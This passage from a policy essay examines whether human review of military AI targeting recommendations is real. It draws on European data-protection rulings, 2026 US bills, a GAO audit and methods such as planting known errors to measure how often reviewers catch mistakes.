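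Minab supports the general claim better than the particular worry about speed. Commanders had the authority to take the site off the list and had warnings that some of their intelligence was old. Their approval did not protect the school because nobody had compared the record with the actual place. Haste made that comparison less likely on the day, but someone could have made it at any time since about 2017.

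None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon. They came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, gave a military view on a panel in March. She said she always returns to human responsibility, because in the end a commander has to answer for what happens, and neither the software nor the people who wrote it will do so.

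This is a serious answer, since a commander who expects to be held accountable for a strike has a strong reason to check it first. The incentive is weaker if the inquiry takes most of a year and its findings stay secret. It also has little effect on an officer who believes that a person or program has already checked the data.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Schogol, a reporter for Task & Purpose, that what matters most is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. Maven supports it, at least as officials describe the system. But some staff at Central Command seem to have left part of the checking to Maven, which can happen even when a system does not control the kill chain.

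## Rules and measurements that test whether review is real

European courts have had to decide when a person's approval adds so little that the machine has in effect decided alone. Their cases concern loans and taxi drivers and arise under data-protection law, which does not govern military targeting. The cases are still useful because regulators and judges had to work out what a reviewer must do for the review to count, while companies argued their reviewers had done enough.

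### The test in European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows some exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software produced.

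In joint guidelines finalised in February 2018, Europe's data-protection regulators warn that a company cannot escape the rule on solely automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. This test is close to the idea of functional autonomy because it depends on what the reviewer changes.

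In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

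An army that calls its targeting software only a source of information, while its officers nearly always act on the recommendations, makes much the same argument as SCHUFA did. The ruling is awkward to apply, though, because careful reviewers would also rely strongly on an excellent program.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its human review of account closures was much more than symbolic. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and said that a specialist team had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that, among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. A parallel judgment required Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, to explain automated decisions about its drivers, such as those involving fraud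 scores.

The burden of proof probably mattered as much as the standard. Uber lost because it had to show that its review was real and could not. When a defence official says that a human is always in the loop, no court or regulator normally asks for evidence of what that human does.

Britain put the test into law with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The act makes the definition clearer but weakens the prohibition on solely automated decisions, which it allows in more circumstances than before, provided that people can contest them and ask for human intervention.

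The Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each person would very likely fail the regulators' test, because by his account he did not consider the relevant data.

The test relies on someone bringing a case. An Uber driver knows he has lost his account and can ask a court to find out why. The relatives of someone killed in an air strike may never learn whether software recommended the target, so for military targeting, the armed force or an inspector with access to its records would have to apply the test.

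### What the US proposals of 2026 would require

Members of Congress proposed several rules on human review in 2026. One way to compare them is to ask whether an officer could comply by approving each target after reading the software's summary for twenty seconds.

The most detailed definition is in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Democratic senator Mark Kelly introduced in June. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander's or operator's ability "to exercise informed human agency". This includes understanding the operational context, being able to supervise and stop the use of force, and ensuring that the force used is lawful.

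The officer with twenty seconds would probably satisfy this definition, because it concerns what people are able to do. An officer who could reject a target but never does still has that ability. The word "informed" might support a stricter reading, but designers have to meet the bill's requirements only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the phrase "when appropriate given system design" appears four times. A developer could build a system for very fast approval and then argue that slower supervision would not suit the design. The Pentagon's testing office would have to certify only weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision, which leaves out software that recommends targets.

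Some of the bill's less prominent provisions could do more for the quality of review. Systems would have to record target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions for later examination. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, and could report an inadequate display without fear of reprisal. The Pentagon would also collect reports of cases in which AI selected targets contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. These reports would arguably include mistaken recommendations that reviewers rejected, so the department could count the errors people caught.

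The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Kelly's text into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that the committee voted 18 to 9 to send the draft to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it, citing the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency. They add that if his wording became law, it would in effect override the White House's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09, because the department cannot revise a statute.

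Most of the committee's text on autonomy came from a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to Just Security, section 1647 would sort autonomous weapons and targeting AI into two tiers by risk and set a level of human judgment for each. It would also require the military to train staff to question and override the software. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". A similar ban in Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill allows a waiver in extraordinary circumstances, but the committee's does not. Whether twenty seconds would be enough depends on the level of judgment officials assign to each tier.

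Section 1524 of the House committee's version lists subjects that an updated directive must cover, such as human intervention and the traceability of decisions, but leaves the Pentagon to write the rules. Arms Control Today describes this version as less specific and more deferential than the Senate's.

### The July bill and its second source

In July, a bipartisan group led by Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a much shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026). It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system for an intentionally lethal purpose. Any one of the three is enough, so a twenty-second approval would qualify. The requirement also applies to the decision to use the system, so a commander's decision to launch a drone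 might satisfy it even if nobody reviews the drone's targets.

More unusually, the bill would also require a commander or operator, for five years after it becomes law, to verify any target of such a system against "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence." This is looser than "a non-AI source", the description in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. A report that an analyst drafted with a language model would presumably qualify, as would a satellite photograph that software had labelled.

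Even a strict version of this rule might not have prevented the best-known errors. If an officer had checked the school in Minab against the US target database, the entry would have counted as a second source because people had written it years earlier, even though the same entry had caused the mistake. In Gaza, an officer who listened to a target's voice was using evidence that no AI had generated, but he could learn from it only that the target was a man. The bill's test depends only on who or what produced the second source, but a second source is useful if it comes from separate observations and could have contradicted the recommendation.

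The bill exempts missile defence, where there is rarely time for a second check. It went to the House Armed Services Committee, and Axios considered the annual defence bill the most likely way for any such limits to pass.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that published *Hands on the Trigger*, came closest to the European test. In a June letter with two other organisations, it asked Congress to require that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", and said no operator should have to rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. The officer with twenty seconds would usually fail this standard, but might meet it when confirming that a radar site studied for months had not moved. The letter gives no way to determine how much time is enough.

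| Proposal | What it asks of the reviewer | Would a twenty-second approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's bill | Ability to understand, supervise and stop the system | Probably |
| Senate committee's defence bill | "Appropriate" judgment, at a level that depends on risk | Depends on the levels officials set |
| House committee's defence bill | Whatever the updated directive requires | Depends on the Pentagon |
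| July bill | Oversight or approval, and a second source for five years | Yes, if the officer can check the second source quickly |
| June letter | Enough time and information for genuine judgment | Usually not |

Several other Senate bills contain useful provisions. Adam Schiff's bill would have operators assess whether the software's output complies with the law, and would test systems in settings with a realistic civilian presence. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to an additional human reviewer. That would help when software reports low confidence, but it would not have caught the errors of the experimental Air Force program that was usually wrong but reported 90% confidence.

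The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, was close to the defence bill's final form, but Congress still had to pass it and send it to the president. The table lists the provisions that the two committees approved in June, and the final law may differ.

### Whether the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

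A new rule will achieve little if the people building these systems do not follow it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this problem in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, six "Responsible AI" tenets in 2021, and a plan with 64 lines of effort in 2022. By February 2026, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI.

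GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including automatic target recognition. As Eisner reported, four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. The division that supports the guidelines was allowed ten staff but had filled only three posts by February, and GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

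The survey covered only ten projects, some at an early stage, so it cannot establish how common these problems are. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions. The department's January 2026 strategy also changed the emphasis by clarifying, according to GAO, that Responsible AI means using models free from company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

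The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define responsibilities more clearly and address the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October. Its answers about monitoring are the most relevant to human review, because without monitoring after deployment, nobody will know how often a system is wrong or how often its users notice.

### Why a low override rate proves little

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. It combines two quite different things:

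override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject.

Suppose reviewers reject ten of 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 1%. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, it made ten mistakes, and the reviewers may have caught them all. If it is wrong 10% of the time, it made 100 mistakes, so the reviewers caught at most 10% of them and approved at least 90 wrong targets. In either case, they may have caught none, because all ten targets they rejected might have been real.

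Someone who knows the error rate can therefore calculate the maximum possible catch rate, which is the override rate divided by the error rate, but not a corresponding minimum.

A better estimate requires a second team to re-examine a random sample of the targets that reviewers approved, as well as the ones they rejected. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers reject 40 of 2,000 recommendations, and the second team confirms that 30 of those were wrong. It then re-examines 200 of the 1,960 approved targets and finds four mistakes, or 2%. That implies about 39 mistakes among all the approved targets, so the reviewers caught 30 of roughly 69 mistakes, or about 43%. Because the sample contained only four mistakes, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 23% and 73%.

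The second team must also be able to find what the reviewers missed. If it consults the same outdated database, it will approve the same school. The Israeli military's reported check of several hundred Lavender names is the nearest known example of such an audit, but it estimated how often the software was wrong, not how many of those errors officers would have caught.

### Planting known errors

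Airports test their screeners more directly. Bombs are so rare in luggage that most screeners will never see a real one, so managers cannot judge screeners by how many they find. Since the 1990s, airports have used software that occasionally inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag. The screener then sees a message that the object was artificial, whether or not they noticed it, and supervisors receive a detection rate.

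An army could plant recommendations it knows are wrong, such as a crane labelled as a rocket launcher or a school still listed as a military site, among the real ones. The share of planted recommendations that reviewers reject is an estimate of how often they catch errors.

A fairly small test can expose nominal review. If a reviewer's catch rate is d, the chance of missing all of n planted errors is (1 − d)ⁿ. In a test with 30 planted errors, a reviewer with a 10% catch rate would miss them all with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A reviewer who catches none of the 30 therefore has a catch rate below about 10%, at 95% confidence. Ten planted errors would be too few, since a reviewer who missed them all could still have a catch rate as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

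It takes more test errors to establish that a reviewer is good. A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could be from about 61% to 92%. Thirty tests is still a practical number. If one recommendation in 50 is a test, an officer who reviews 60 recommendations a day will see 30 tests in 25 days, and a team of five will together see 30 in five days.

The result is informative only if the planted errors are realistic. If testers plant only obvious errors, such as cranes, reviewers may score well and still approve a building whose label is ten years out of date. Investigations of past mistakes would be a good source of realistic cases, which is another reason to finish and circulate the investigations.

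Planting too many errors would also make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they usually are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers who meet a planted error every few minutes will likewise be more alert than usual. An army that tested permanently might welcome this, since its reviewers would stay more alert to real errors too, but testing only for a week before an inspection would give a misleadingly good result.

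A test on one screen also leaves out the rest of the process. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, years after airports had begun inserting test images. The military equivalent would be to enter a false target at the start of an exercise and see whether any analyst, lawyer or commander stops it. This would show whether several approvers catch more errors than one would, or all rely on the same database entry.

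An airport screener who misses an artificial gun hurts no one, but if an officer approves a planted target with real coordinates and the software then fails to cancel it, an aircraft might attack it. The safest approach is to replay old cases on a copy of the system with no connection to weapons. But officers would then know they were in an exercise and would probably take more care, so the measured catch rate would be closer to their best performance than to their usual one.

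### Time, evidence and freedom to refuse

Targeting software can record when an officer opens a target file, what he or she looks at, and when he or she approves it. If the file contains ten minutes of video and the officer approves it after twenty seconds, the officer did not watch all of the video. A long interval is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because officers can leave a file open without reading it, and will learn to do so if their superiors reward long reviews. An army could sensibly use these logs to choose which approvals to audit, without treating a minimum time as proof of care.

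The log should also record where the evidence came from, because two entries that trace back to the same intercepted phone call are only one piece of evidence. Software could now give every fact in a file the kind of history that Hamre wanted for target locations after the Belgrade bombing. An inspector could then count how many approved targets rested on a single original source, or on information that nobody had checked for several years.

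Whether reviewers are free to refuse is harder to measure, but an inspector could start with what happens after they refuse. If a superior reinstates most rejected targets, the reviewers have little real authority. The inspector could also check whether commanders rate reviewers by how many targets the reviewers approve, and what the system does when nobody answers a recommendation in time. Reviewers have more power if the recommendation then lapses than if it goes ahead.

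Each of these measures can mislead by itself. A unit might have long review times and a high override rate but miss nearly all the planted errors, perhaps because its software never shows reviewers the original evidence. The catch rate is therefore the best single measure, and the others mostly help explain it.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies, compared them with research on how people use algorithms, and found that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies then legitimise faulty and controversial systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the output. That person is also convenient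 to blame if something goes wrong.

Green wrote about civilian government, but Directive 3000.09 has a similar effect. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, so the operator's presence replaces an examination of the system itself.

He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to examine both the justification and the evidence. The July bill would instead require human involvement immediately and ask the Pentagon for a report on the procedures within a year.

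Green's argument is persuasive for systems that an agency could decline to use. But removing a weak reviewer would not necessarily improve a system already in service, since even a hurried officer may stop a gross failure. Testing reviewers would also make it harder to use their presence to legitimize a system. A commander could not easily cite the officer in the loop as a safeguard if a test had shown that such officers caught two of 30 planted errors. The test helps in this way only if somebody outside the unit sees the result.

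### Military objections

Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), by the retired general Eric Wesley and the defence-company chief executive Aaron Poynton, responds to the July bill. They accept that commanders must remain responsible but oppose a rigid requirement for real-time approval. They concede that the click may "become a ritual" when an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and is under fire has seconds to confirm the system's conclusion. They would have a commander exercise judgment earlier, by setting the area, duration, type of target and conditions for aborting. They also warn that adversaries may not accept the same limits.

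This argument is good for drones hunting armoured vehicles on a battlefield, but much weaker for attacks on a house or a naval compound. The article says that systems that operate in populated areas or select people should have the strictest requirements for direct review. Most of the doubtful approvals in Gaza fell into these categories.

Wesley and Poynton cite John Murray, a former head of Army Futures Command. Murray recalled that the Army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle if he correctly identified 80% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards, whereas experimental algorithms reached about 98.8%. Wesley and Poynton ask what a human safety standard protects if the machine is so much more accurate.

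A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still prevent most of its wrongful attacks. Suppose the algorithm nominates 1,000 vehicles, 12 of them wrongly, and a gunner who is right 80% of the time checks each one. If his mistakes are independent of the machine's, he will reject nine or ten of the 12 wrong targets, along with about 198 real ones. An army under heavy attack might find losing that many real targets unacceptable, while one choosing houses to bomb in a crowded city might accept it. Comparing accuracy rates is not enough to decide whether the review is worthwhile, because it counts sparing an enemy tank and killing a family as equal mistakes. If the gunner sees the machine's answer before he decides, his errors may not be independent, and automation bias could lower his catch rate well below 80%.

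Wesley and Poynton also compare autonomous weapons with driverless cars. They cite an analysis of 56.7 million miles in which Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and conclude that people eventually judge a technology by how it performs. That is a strong reason to measure human review as well. Researchers could count Waymo's crashes, but armed forces publish almost nothing about how many wrong targets their software recommends or their officers approve.

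An army has good reason not to publish detailed results from tests of its reviewers, because an enemy who knew that they miss a certain kind of decoy would build more of that kind. The army could still give the results to inspectors with security clearances. Kelly's bill takes this approach to incidents, with classified briefings for Congress at least twice a year. The army could also disclose that it tests its reviewers, and the share of errors they must catch, without revealing which errors they miss.

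Testing would add little work compared with what targeting already takes. If one recommendation in 50 were a test, reviewers would have about 2% more work. Re-examining 200 approved targets for twenty minutes each would take 67 hours, less than two weeks' work for one person. But the people best qualified to do it are scarce, and the Pentagon has been cutting its civilian-protection and testing staff.

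Most of these measurements need not delay an attack, since logs accumulate in the background and auditors can work on closed cases. Requiring a second source does take time. The July bill would have the Pentagon report how far its procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. Congress can reasonably ask for this, but some of the prevented attacks would have been mistakes. Unless the report counted those separately, it would treat stopping them as a drawback of the procedures.
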